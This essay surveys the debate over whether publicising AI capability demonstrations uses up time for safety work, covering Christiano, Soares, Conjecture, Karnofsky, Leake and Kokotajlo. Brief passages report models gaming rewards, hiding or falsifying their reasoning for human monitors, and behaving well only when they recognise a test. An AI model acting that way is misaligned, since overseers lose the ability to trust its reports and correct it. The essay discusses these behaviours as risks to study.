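# Does publicising what AI can do use up the time left for safety work?

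## What the argument is about and how it arose

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to publicise what AI systems can do. Publicising impressive results may draw money, talent and competitors into the field, and so bring dangerous systems closer before researchers know how to make them safe. It may also persuade governments and the public to take precautions. In this debate, "timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach some dangerous or transformative level. An act that brings that date forward "shortens" timelines, or "burns" time that could have gone to safety work.

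Suppose a researcher connects a publicly available language model to a web browser and a code editor, and it finishes a job that her team thought was years away. She could post a video, write privately to the developer or a government office, or say nothing. ARC Evals, a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, faced a version of this choice in 2023. It had been studying agents (language models wrapped in software that lets them take a series of actions) built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. That summer the team published a description of some of the work, but left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and any close discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped set up the project, argued that the team should eventually share a good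 deal more, though he knew that many of his readers would disagree.

People take three main positions on whether to publicise what AI can do. Some hold that anyone who fears advanced AI should keep striking results quiet, because safety work lacks time more than anything else. Others, including Christiano, hold that developers and governments will take precautions only if they can see what AI systems do, and that this is worth some loss of time. A third group thinks that a single post or demonstration changes almost nothing, so worrying about it does more harm than good.

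### From a demonstration to lost time

A capability demonstration is anything that publicly shows an AI system can do something, whether through a release, paper, test result, video or post. The argument against making one depends on a sequence of causes and effects, and it fails if any step is wrong.

A demonstration of what AI can do uses up time for safety work only if it changes what someone believes and that person can act on the new belief. Christiano doubts that this happens much among the people who push progress fastest, where it would do the most harm. He argues that people who work with language models already have a strong feel for what the models can do, so outsiders learn the most from published evidence.

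The new belief must then bring in money, talent or competition. For example, an investor who had underrated the technology funds a start-up, or a large company moves engineers onto a rival product. Christiano accepts that this happens and adds a route that needs no investor, in which a good evaluation shows researchers where a model fails, and so what to fix. How strong these two links are depends on whether demonstrations bring in money and rivals that would otherwise have stayed away, which is a factual question. The example most people have in mind is ChatGPT.

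The argument also assumes that more money and more people produce faster progress, which is less certain than it sounds. A factory owner who doubles every input at least doubles output, since the factory can do the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, because a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that the work can be divided into different useful tasks that people can do at the same time and then combine.

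For the argument to hold, faster progress today must also bring dangerous systems sooner, and the dispute over this step is about "overhang". An overhang is ability that existing models or hardware could already provide but that nobody has yet developed, so it may arrive suddenly. Christiano's example from 2023 is a world that spends billions of dollars on larger language models and only millions on agents built from them, where a modest later investment in agents would produce a jump. Someone who improves agents now speeds up progress now, but also uses up easy gains that others would have made later, so later progress is slower and part of the lost time is regained. Staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, rejected this reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). They saw no clear difference between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability, and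 thought that both move the field forward.

Finally, the argument requires that safety work needed the lost time. That depends on how much of the work is serial, meaning that its steps must be done in order and adding people can't speed them up. Ten people can run ten experiments in the time one person takes to run one, but they can't have the fifth idea in a sequence before somebody has had the fourth. Bensinger and Soares (2022), in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, argue that serial research is the bottleneck in making AI safe, and that studying ever more capable models mostly helps with work that can be done in parallel. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people in all areas.) Christiano expects a day of safety work to be worth far more once researchers have powerful systems to study. Like the disagreement about overhang, this one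 bears on whether faster progress now leaves less time later.

A second chain has the same starting point. The person whose beliefs change may be a minister, a voter or the head of security at an AI company, and the result may be a law, a tighter security policy or a slower launch. If that happens often enough, demonstrations can gain more time than they use up, or make the remaining time safer. So a person who accepts every link of the first chain can still favour publicity, and the remaining question is whether demonstrations lead people to take precautions.

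Each link should be compared with what would have happened otherwise. The difference is the act's counterfactual effect, which can be small even when the visible effect is large. A commenter on the Conjecture essay proposed measuring how much an advance shortened timelines by estimating how long the rest of the field would have needed to make it. The commenter assumed a simple model in which AI ability *C* grows in proportion to its present level, or d*C*/d*t* = *kC*. A sudden doubling of ability then brings every later threshold closer by one doubling time, however early the doubling happens. If ability doubles once a year, a 5% gain brings those thresholds about 26 days closer. Real progress may not follow this curve, and another commenter thought that early gains might shorten timelines more on a steeper one.

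### Five acts that are easy to confuse

The debate involves at least five distinct acts, but writers on all sides talk about "advancing capabilities" or "hype" as though each were a single activity. A researcher with a startling result, for example, is in a different position from the company that built the model.

- Releasing a system. Customers can pay for it, rivals can study it and the public can form a view of it. Release is still a separate matter from development. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) describes a developer that uses an unreleased model internally to build a more capable successor, in which case a later launch date need not slow anything down.
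- Publishing a method. This gives rivals the recipe. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to the Conjecture staff, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and AI companies began to train models for it only once it was public. Christiano tells the story differently. He says that people found the trick several times independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and that it failed to spread because few people had access and it did not yet work very well. On the first account silence held the field back considerably, and on the second hardly at all.
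- Announcing a result without the method. Such an announcement is an existence proof: rivals learn that the thing is possible, and so that a search for it will not be wasted. Bensinger and Soares want researchers to withhold these announcements too. They admit that secret work leaks over time and still shortens timelines, only by less.
- Publishing an evaluation of someone else's system. The evaluator has built no new model, and may only be telling the developer's customers what the developer already knows. The boundary is not perfectly clean, however. Testing an agent properly can mean building a good one, and Christiano's list of things worth sharing includes details of agent design that might slightly improve on the state of the art.
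- Writing a post about what is already public. The post adds attention and perhaps a new interpretation, but no new ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose advice to worried readers appears in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), called spreading hype "not great" and added that few people could do much harm that way unless they had a large audience.

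Much of the harshest language in the debate concerns none of the last three. When Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities, he was addressing those who push the frontier directly and for its own sake. He made an exception for safety researchers who advance capabilities as a side effect they regret. An argument against building a stronger model applies to filming an existing one only with a further premise about attention. Soares held such a premise. He praised the AI company DeepMind for publicising AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft, less than it could have, and for what he took to be a deliberate effort to keep AGI from looking glamorous.

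### How the dispute developed

The worry predates the AI products that made it urgent. Yudkowsky (2013), a founder of MIRI, asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether slower world economic growth would be good news. "FAI" stood for friendly AI, a system that shares human aims. He guessed that unfriendly AI would be easier for many people to build in parallel and would need a shorter sequence of insights, so general economic growth would favour it over friendly AI. He also warned against picking out one good effect of faster progress and forgetting that the same progress brings the danger closer, a mistake that each side has since accused the other of in some form.

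At that stage the concern was about research ideas, since safety researchers had few startling systems to show. In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 Update* announced that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. One reason was that nobody could tell in advance which insights about safe AI would also help people build unsafe AI. But MIRI also thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and slow to write up, and its researchers reported thinking more freely in private. The policy is therefore weaker evidence of alarm about publicity than people sometimes claim.

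The argument sharpened after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within weeks, Bensinger and Soares asked OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI groups at Google and Meta to pause work on capabilities, or at least to stop publishing it. They added that any one organisation would do good by stopping even if no other did, which turned a question about industry policy into one about what each organisation should do. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In the same period, Conjecture staff called for a much higher standard of proof for anyone who advanced capabilities in the name of safety. They argued that money, prestige and excitement already favour such work, so plausible arguments for it will always be easy to find.

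The replies came from within the same small community. In July 2023 Christiano defended sharing and remarked that the arguments against it had mostly never been spelled out. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* was angrier. It described researchers who avoided publishing safety work, or avoided AI altogether, for fear of speeding it up, and it argued that their absence would leave the field to people who did not believe in the danger. Governments listen to warnings about AI partly because famous AI researchers sign them, and those researchers became famous by advancing the technology. A commenter found the tone mocking and the generalisations too broad, but agreed that the drawbacks were real and wanted people to weigh them case by case.

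By 2026, some of the people developing advanced AI were asking for slower progress. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive joined them in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but made sense now that AI was helping to build its own successors. White (2026), in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

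This changes who is on which side. Bensinger and Soares had wanted both less building and less publishing. Amodei wants slower building with more outside scrutiny, including independent evaluators who work inside the companies and report incidents. A person can now consistently hold that AI is moving too fast and that the public should see much more of it.

The older worry persists in a new form, because a company that leads the field continually shows others what AI can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei defends Anthropic's aim of setting an example on safety that rivals feel pressure to copy. He says this works best when the company is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied on 2 December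 that Anthropic's example leads rivals to copy its speed along with its safety practices, and that this is not worthwhile if those practices are, as he believes, still badly inadequate.

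## The case for holding demonstrations back

Bensinger and Soares think the world should pause work that brings AGI closer until researchers understand alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. They don't expect that pause to happen, so their advice to keep impressive AI results quiet is a fallback for people who will continue the work anyway.

The case starts from the premise that safety researchers already have plenty to study. Understanding of existing models lags far behind what those models can do, so Soares thinks nobody needs a stronger one to find a better approach. He and Bensinger grant that a finished AGI would make experiments more informative. But if it arrived tomorrow, they would expect the technology to spread, and somebody to destroy the world by accident, before researchers had learned enough from it. They also think that people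 should build AGI eventually and that never doing so would be a catastrophe, so what they object to is building it before the safety work is done.

People who favour holding demonstrations back also assume that one organisation does good by stopping alone, which is true only if rivals would not soon have made the same advance.

A company that refuses to pause can still stop publishing, which is a much smaller sacrifice. The two think the field should ideally publish almost nothing about capabilities, not even existence proofs. But in the same essay they welcome franker public discussion of AGI, praise OpenAI for publishing its plans, and encourage DeepMind and Anthropic to do the same.

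### How an existence proof helps a rival

Announcing that something can be done can help a rival do it, even if the announcement doesn't explain how. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished specific data, such as a blueprint for a bomb, from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make one. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea and can work out the details. Bostrom added that sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will manage it.

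Suppose a laboratory is considering a project that would cost $50 million and earn $300 million if it worked. Its researchers think there is a 20% chance that the project is possible with current methods, and a 50% chance that they would succeed if it is. The expected return is 0.2 × 0.5 × $300 million, or $30 million, which is less than the cost, so the laboratory doesn't fund it. Then a competitor announces that it has done the same thing, without explaining how. The 20% chance becomes 100%, the expected return rises to 0.5 × $300 million, or $150 million, and the laboratory funds the project.

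An existence proof also changes how long people keep trying. A team might start by thinking that a result has a 50% chance of being possible and that, if it is, each attempt has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, the team should lower its estimate that the result is possible to about 26%, and it may well give up. If a rival has already shown that the result is possible, the team can blame the same three failures on its method and has more reason to try another.

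Both effects depend on surprise, so announcing a result that everyone already expected changes little. One commenter on the Bensinger and Soares essay argued that Gopher, a DeepMind language model, drew little attention because it showed only that DeepMind was now building language models too, which people could have guessed. Soares has similarly argued that an unusual line of research rarely shortens timelines, but may shorten them a lot when it does, because nobody else was about to have the idea. He thinks mainstream work is more likely to shorten them by a little, and he advises caution about publishing both kinds.

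Drawing attention to results that are already public poses a different problem, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Someone looking for a powerful technique, for good or ill, has too many possibilities to explore, and discussing the most promising ones narrows the search. This is the main reason to worry about a post that reveals nothing new. For example, a researcher who posts a video of a public model doing something startling shows competitors which project deserves a closer look.

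Secrecy also has limits. Bostrom describes a country with a large military lead whose secrecy can keep it only about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemies. Rushing to develop the next generation may not extend that lead, and may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. The country may do best to advance as slowly as it can while staying safely ahead. Bensinger and Soares likewise prefer no capability work to secret capability work, because they expect secrets to leak.

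Clumsy secrecy can make things worse, because an adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, an AI company that abruptly stops publishing on one topic may draw attention to it. Bostrom catalogues the ways true information can do harm and leaves open how common or serious those harms are. His paper therefore supports the claim that existence proofs can help rivals, but gives no reason to think they usually help much.

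### Hype and quiet publication

A commenter on the Bensinger and Soares essay argued that hyping a result does more harm than publishing it without fanfare, because hype gets other organisations to pay attention, points them towards the most effective kind of capability work, and makes it politically easier to win support for a big project. The commenter expected that heavy media coverage of GPT-3 had made it much easier for people at Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, to get the money and backing to train PaLM, a very large language model. They also expected a product that visibly made a lot of money to have a similar effect.

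The commenter offered no evidence for this guess about a company's internal politics, but it points to a way publicity could matter that the existence-proof argument leaves out. Google's researchers could read OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, so they hardly needed press coverage. If publicity made a difference, it was probably by impressing the managers who controlled the budget.

The second commenter found the story believable but was less sure that quiet publication is safer. Suppose someone had realised in 2018 that language models would become far more capable just by getting larger. Persuading everybody of this would have shortened timelines a great deal, but a quiet paper that convinced only OpenAI and DeepMind might have done about as much damage, because those companies were explicitly trying to build AGI. The commenter also doubted that good capability work can stay quiet in such a closely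 watched field. Both commenters suspected that it was already too late to keep attention away from large language models.

In 2023, Soares cited DeepMind as an example of restraint. He wrote that the company had been at the forefront of hype about AGI from about 2013 to 2016. A reader gave the example of a heavily publicised match between its Go program and a top professional, followed by a documentary. Soares thought that DeepMind's later reticence had probably hurt its position in the race, but he hedged his praise heavily and conceded that its results might just have been harder to hype. He regretted that it had published Chinchilla, a study of how to train language models more efficiently, and he still wanted it to stop capability research until alignment was much better understood. He advised people against doing such research, but told those who would do it anyway to choose an employer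 that could keep it private.

Several readers doubted the example. One pointed out that DeepMind had promoted other systems eagerly in the same years. Another thought it had kept fairly quiet about AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, because the project had only partly succeeded. In this reader's view, the program had fallen short because it never played an official series against the best human player, and strong players learned to beat it. A third replied that a company trying to calm excitement might say least about the results it thought most important. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company is quiet out of restraint or because its results were disappointing, which makes restraint hard to reward.

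Quiet communication may also do little when a product is useful. According to one commenter, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with little more than a blog post and a pleasant interface, and the excitement followed because people found it useful. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching it would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. But OpenAI added that its recent launches had shown that a quiet launch can achieve little when a new ability is easy to use. If so, there is a stronger case for holding back a system's release than for holding back publicity about it.

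### A higher standard of proof

A person can accept all of this and still find a reason why her own project is an exception. Conjecture's staff wrote *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* for such people, addressing readers who see more than a 10% chance that badly aligned AI leads to catastrophe. They argue that these readers should consider speeding up public progress towards AGI plainly bad, much as stealing is. Most people accept that an emergency might justify stealing, but they want very good evidence of the emergency, especially if the person stealing stands to gain from it.

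The standard is high partly because money and prestige draw people towards capability work. People who stand to gain from going ahead will find arguments for it whether or not the conclusion is true, so a plausible argument is weaker evidence than it looks.

The other reason for holding back is that any group can go ahead without asking the rest. Suppose ten groups independently consider a project that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%, even though each group is usually right, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The Conjecture staff conclude that the case for accelerating AI should be overwhelming before anyone acts on it.

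That argument was about people who deliberately advance capabilities in the name of safety, but both reasons also apply to demonstrations. A striking video can bring its maker followers, job offers and funding, and anyone with access to the model can post one.

Rohin Shah, who had worked on AI safety at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and at DeepMind, objected that these rewards did not motivate the safety researchers he knew. He expected many of them to feel uneasy about contributing to a problem that could end humanity. Their friends and colleagues gave them status for working on safety and disapproved of capability work. Many also preferred philosophical or mathematical puzzles to engineering. Wishful thinking was the only pressure on his opponents' list that he thought might affect him. He added that people had put far more effort into persuading safety researchers to be cautious than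 into persuading them to advance capabilities. The only arguments he could find for advancing capabilities were a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by somebody else.

The Conjecture staff answered that safety researchers are part of the wider world, care about status and often work for companies that build advanced AI. Shah agreed that status and colleagues' beliefs matter a lot, but thought the colleagues who matter most are other safety researchers. Those researchers, after all, put the chance of catastrophe above 10% because of arguments from their own community, even though most of the world was telling them the idea was silly.

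Shah's reply is persuasive about full-time safety researchers, and it suggests that some of them may be too cautious. It applies less to everyone else who can publish a demonstration, including start-up founders, engineers and people with large followings, because they do face the rewards that Conjecture described. It also does not weaken the point about acting alone, since honest mistakes are enough to produce the curse.

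### Warnings that make people race

Another commenter on the Conjecture essay gave a reason for caution even about warnings: some people who had learned to take AI risk seriously had arguably responded by pushing capabilities faster. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows how this can happen by asking the reader to imagine trying to make a friend care about the dangers of AI. The friend has to accept that AI could become extremely powerful within his lifetime, and also that building it hastily could be disastrous. He won't care about the danger until he believes in the power, so the power has to be explained first. But it is also easier to understand, and may be all he takes away. He then decides that the people or countries he likes must build powerful AI first, and helps them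 do it.

Karnofsky calls this way of thinking the competition frame, in which what matters is who gets there first. In the caution frame, a race could leave everyone worse off, including the winner. He sees merit in both, but expects people to overrate competition. He worries most about governments, especially national security officials, because he thinks they are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers to the whole world. He says he has seen his story play out in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check them.

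Karnofsky would prefer people not to spread two kinds of message in isolation. One is that AI is enormously important and may arrive soon. The other is that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how, or with all the emphasis on the risks that are easiest to grasp. Listeners may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful" and want AI for that reason. They may also form a crude picture of the danger, see that particular problem solved, and decide that it is now safe to develop AI at full speed. Karnofsky prefers messages that give people a reason not to rush, above all that a badly aligned AI could turn on the people who built it.

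An impressive video shows that AI is powerful but usually leaves out why haste is dangerous. A reader of Karnofsky's essay made a similar point, that people can easily see exciting demos of new AI systems, whereas the arguments for danger take effort to follow. A demonstration of a model deceiving its user would convey the danger better than one of a model writing software.

Karnofsky thinks a world in which nobody had tried to raise awareness of AI risk might have more time left but would have almost nobody working on the problem, and he judges that world to be worse than ours. He still took precautions with his own essays on why this could be the most important century in history. He raised the danger of misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful AI might come, and he hoped that talk of a whole century would be less exciting to the people who worried him most. He also accepted podcast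 invitations but didn't seek them out, because he thought hosts who came to him would treat the subject more carefully. He doesn't claim to have got the balance right.

One reader, Peter Slattery, thought the risk had already shrunk. He argued that by January 2023 everyone on LinkedIn was seeing posts about ChatGPT, so a post about AI safety was unlikely to be what first alerted someone to AI's potential and led them to speed up its development. This argument works better for general claims that AI is powerful than for a demonstration of a particular new ability.

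Later political debate gave some support to Karnofsky's fear about governments. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares discusses an AI bill that failed to become law. He notes that Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would set the United States behind China, and that J.D. Vance said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Other people had told Soares that the bill was slightly too controversial. He concluded that politicians had never understood it as a response to the threat of extinction, and he wants people to speak about that threat more bluntly. The two politicians' remarks show that an audience can hear a safety proposal entirely in terms of competition, though they can't show that warnings caused anyone to race. Soares's reaction also shows that someone who wants less said about what AI can do may still want much more said about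 the danger it poses to people.

### The strictest version

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake went much further and urged people to stop publishing ideas about AI, including most safety research. Leake argued that building a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is much harder than building one without regard to safety, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier task. An idea that helps both efforts equally would therefore bring disaster closer. Leake wanted researchers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than capabilities, and thought the answer was almost never yes. Leake expected research that makes models easier to understand, for example, to mainly help companies such as OpenAI build stronger ones.

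Leake allowed no exemption for ideas that were already public, arguing that if 85% of the people who could use an idea have noticed it, there is still no reason to make it 87%. Even a tiny effect in the wrong direction counted against publishing. Leake also thought that labelling an idea as frightening didn't help, because people would learn from the label that the idea is powerful. Researchers could talk privately with colleagues they trusted, but Leake admitted that no good system for this existed and that alignment would be harder to solve without open discussion. In the comments, Leake made some exceptions, mainly for work on what goals an AI should have, and explained that one aim of the post was to get people to consider the effects of publishing at all.

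The reply most relevant to demonstrations was that useful capability ideas are rare. One researcher wrote that it is hard to think of something that advances AI much, and harder still to convince anyone of it without a long record of being right. Every AI researcher already has a favourite idea, but they don't know which ideas work, and finding out usually takes experiments. Another commenter added that newcomers tend to overestimate how original their insights are, and that if they are too frightened to test them, they never find out.

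Silence would also slow safety research considerably. One commenter supposed that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, progress there would speed up by less than 10%. If they stopped publishing and this halved their output, safety research would slow by 50%. The ten-to-one ratio and the halved output are both assumptions, and safety work could contribute disproportionately to capabilities. A critic of the calculation cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people rate highly. It began as safety research and helped OpenAI turn an erratic text predictor into a popular product. Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that a simpler one, training models to imitate good answers, works nearly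 as well.

Much of this disagreement is about how valuable current safety research is. One commenter, who knew of very few capability advances, if any, that came from alignment work, agreed that people should stop if the research did nothing for alignment. Most of the researchers who replied thought it did enough good to be worth publishing.

The best argument that publishing ideas does little to help rivals is less reassuring about demonstrations. If ideas are plentiful but knowledge of which ones work is scarce, an untested idea in a blog post gives rivals little, while a public demonstration gives them evidence that something works, even when its maker keeps the method secret.

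## The case for showing what AI systems can do

Evidence that helps a rival can also help the people who decide how to guard, test or regulate a model. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argues that a broad understanding of what AI can do would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Writing in July 2023, he thought most of the danger over the next few years came from the possibility that AI would take humanity by surprise.

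ARC Evals, the team he was advising, is now called METR and still explains its work this way. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR's founder said its basic mission was to keep dangerous AI from catching the world unprepared.

### How underestimating a model causes harm

A developer that underrates its own model will probably spend too little on protecting it. Arguments for security spending depend on how much damage a stolen model could do, which depends on what the model can do. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model will be stolen and that the thief could cause $50 million of damage. Its expected loss is $5 million, so a $20 million upgrade that would prevent the theft looks wasteful. If tests then show that the thief could cause $1 billion of damage, the expected loss rises to $100 million and the upgrade is well worth its cost.

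Even careful developers can fail if they underestimate their model. A company might assume that its model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust good behaviour that the model shows only because it has recognised the test. Or it might assume that the model couldn't find a way around human control, and never check. Christiano considers this kind of mistake one of the easiest ways for risk management to fail, because the company believes its precautions are adequate.

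He expects governments to respond mainly to dangerous abilities. An AI system seizing control of a data centre would get their attention without any help from evaluators. Short of that, he thinks information about capabilities will strongly influence policy, and will matter more to governments than to investors or researchers. He also expects clear evidence to make reckless policies harder to defend.

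Christiano thinks people with very different views of AI can accept this part of his case. Scientists usually presume that accurate information reduces risk unless somebody gives a strong argument that it won't. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Christiano about a great deal, describes AI disaster scenarios in which people wildly underestimate what a model can do. Christiano admits that Yudkowsky would probably still oppose sharing. That position is consistent, since an evaluator could warn the developer and the government privately. Private warnings would address a company's ignorance of its own model, but they would do less to create the public agreement that Christiano thinks policy depends on.

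### Who learns from published evidence

Christiano expects little acceleration partly because he thinks people who work with language models already know roughly what they can do. He also thinks the most enthusiastic developers were already pushing so hard that they were running short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so one more enthusiast adds less than the last one did. And recent progress had come mostly from making models larger and more efficient, which hadn't required researchers to know in detail what the models could do. Government and company policy seems to him more sensitive to consensus and clarity.

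He believes that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent", and that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from acceleration. He calls the second figure a wild guess and doesn't derive it from data. He also says that the benefit is hard to quantify because nobody has a good way to measure understanding.

If better understanding cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, his guessed ratio of 5 to 10 would mean that the resulting acceleration raised the risk by only 2% to 4%. The ratio already reflects his belief that time is worth more later than now, and his doubt that any single influence on AI progress is as large as people fear. A reader who disagrees with him on either point would choose a lower ratio. Still, sharing would do more harm than good only if the acceleration added at least five times as much risk as he supposes, or if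 better understanding removed at most a fifth as much.

Christiano knew that such a lopsided conclusion might look suspicious. He answered that he had helped to start the evaluation project because he already thought its benefits far outweighed its downsides, and had not invented the reasons afterwards. He agreed that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus about a risk, but believed that most safety researchers favoured sharing. He also argued that silence was not necessarily safer, because trying to limit public understanding could itself end in catastrophe.

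### What Christiano does not defend

Christiano thinks AI agents have safety advantages, but he does not defend deliberately speeding them up for the sake of safety. In 2023 he had in mind agents that broke a job into steps a person could read and judge. If such agents worked well, developers could reach a given level of ability with weaker underlying models, which he thought less likely to deceive anyone. He also saw an overhang in agents that it might be better to use up early. He guessed, without much confidence, that progress on agents was good on balance. Still, he would "strongly discourage" people from working on agents for the sake of safety, because commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements and one more person would achieve little.

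Christiano's view of agents therefore makes him less worried about what an evaluation might accidentally reveal, but the case for sharing doesn't depend on that view. One reader who was much less sure about agents still accepted everything Christiano said about the value of understanding, and Christiano agreed that either argument was enough by itself.

Later evidence has weakened the argument about agents. Christiano thought they might become as useful as people before any serious "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score by cheating on the task. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that models had become better at gaming their rewards as they grew more capable. Her sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Readable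 steps are much less reassuring if they don't show how the model reached its decision.

### Meeting AI in small steps

A separate argument is that systems should be released gradually, so that people get used to each one before a stronger one arrives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many people at the company thought the safest future was one where AGI comes early and then improves slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* (2023) tries to reconstruct the reasoning. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) The paper's two authors didn't work at OpenAI, and neither was fully persuaded by the case they set out.

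People mostly learn to handle the AI systems they have already encountered. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the one before, researchers can use the older model to help control the newer one, lawmakers can respond to harms they have seen, and the public can learn what to trust. For example, a bank that has dealt with cloned voices in phone calls will have some defences ready when cloned video arrives. A large jump in capability might overwhelm researchers, lawmakers and the public at once.

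Holding a model back can create a jump in the capabilities the public sees. A competitor may release something similar a little later, or the same developer may later release a much stronger successor, and the public then goes from the old system to the new one with nothing in between. On this view, releasing a powerful model can be safer than withholding it, if the developer has good reason to think that model is safe.

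The gradual-release argument differs from Christiano's. Officials can learn from test results what a model does without anyone releasing it, but the argument for gradual release is that societies also need practice with AI. OpenAI also claims that developers should build AGI sooner so that its later stages go more slowly. A person can want the public to use existing models without wanting anyone to hurry the next one.

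The first commenter on the essay objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines the speed and a company can only choose whether to push harder. The commenter favoured pushing harder, based on two imagined worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. Nearly all of that difference comes from the increase from 5% to 50%, for which the commenter gave no evidence.

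Other readers questioned whether people would adapt. One thought that even a slow takeoff would be very fast for a society, and that practice would stop helping once AI became capable enough. Another had tried the argument on several people worried about AI, who took it for motivated reasoning. Their suspicion is understandable when the company making the argument also sells the models, but the argument could still be correct.

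### The AI Village and the reversal test

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted donors to fund a demonstration that might reach millions of people. *My pitch for the AI Village* (Kokotajlo, 2025) described a website where anyone could watch four AI agents pursue a long, open-ended goal. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a group chat. In their first season they raised $2,000 for charity. They then organised an event in San Francisco, which 23 people attended. It was held in a park because the agents had failed to book a venue. Kokotajlo gave the project $100,000 and hoped it would repeatedly go viral.

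He worried little about adding to the hype, since AI companies already had plenty, and more that the Village would help capability researchers improve their agents. One reader thought capability tests probably did net harm unless their makers stopped AI companies from practising on them. The same reader expected a successful Village to inspire imitators who cared nothing for safety.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments with a reversal test. If spreading information about what AIs can do is harmful, then reducing it should be helpful, so he asked whether he ought to suppress it or advise AI companies to go silent about it. He clearly thought not. His main remaining hope was that people outside the companies would notice how poorly anyone understands these systems and would end the race to build stronger ones. He admitted that this was a leap of faith in humanity, and that his faith might be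 misplaced.

His critic answered that the two cases aren't equivalent. Sharing what people already know about a model's competence seems good, but finding out may give companies a test they can run repeatedly to improve their models. Kokotajlo conceded the point and agreed that a proper reversal test would concern information the companies don't already have. Another commenter on *My pitch for the AI Village* cited ImageNet as a warning. Researchers built this collection of labelled photographs to measure how well programs recognise images, and the commenter credited it with starting the modern boom in AI.

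The reversal test shows that few people in this debate would be comfortable suppressing what is already known. It is a weaker argument against someone who declines to build a new test of AI capabilities, because choosing not to produce information is different from hiding it.

### Developing AI in secret

Kokotajlo once thought that openness about AGI would set off a race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety. He explains why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He argues that rivals now race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that the Chinese government would probably learn of an American breakthrough anyway. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy might likewise hide AGI mainly from legislators, outside scientists and the public.

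A few dozen people inside one company would then have to decide whether a system more capable than any before it was trustworthy, while their employer hurried to build the next. Kokotajlo thinks openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to that question. He proposes that a company whose models passed some threshold publish its best internal test results and its reasons for thinking that it wasn't endangering the public. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally. He doesn't want companies to publish a model's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run it. He says he isn't confident in the general argument, and is even less confident in these proposals.

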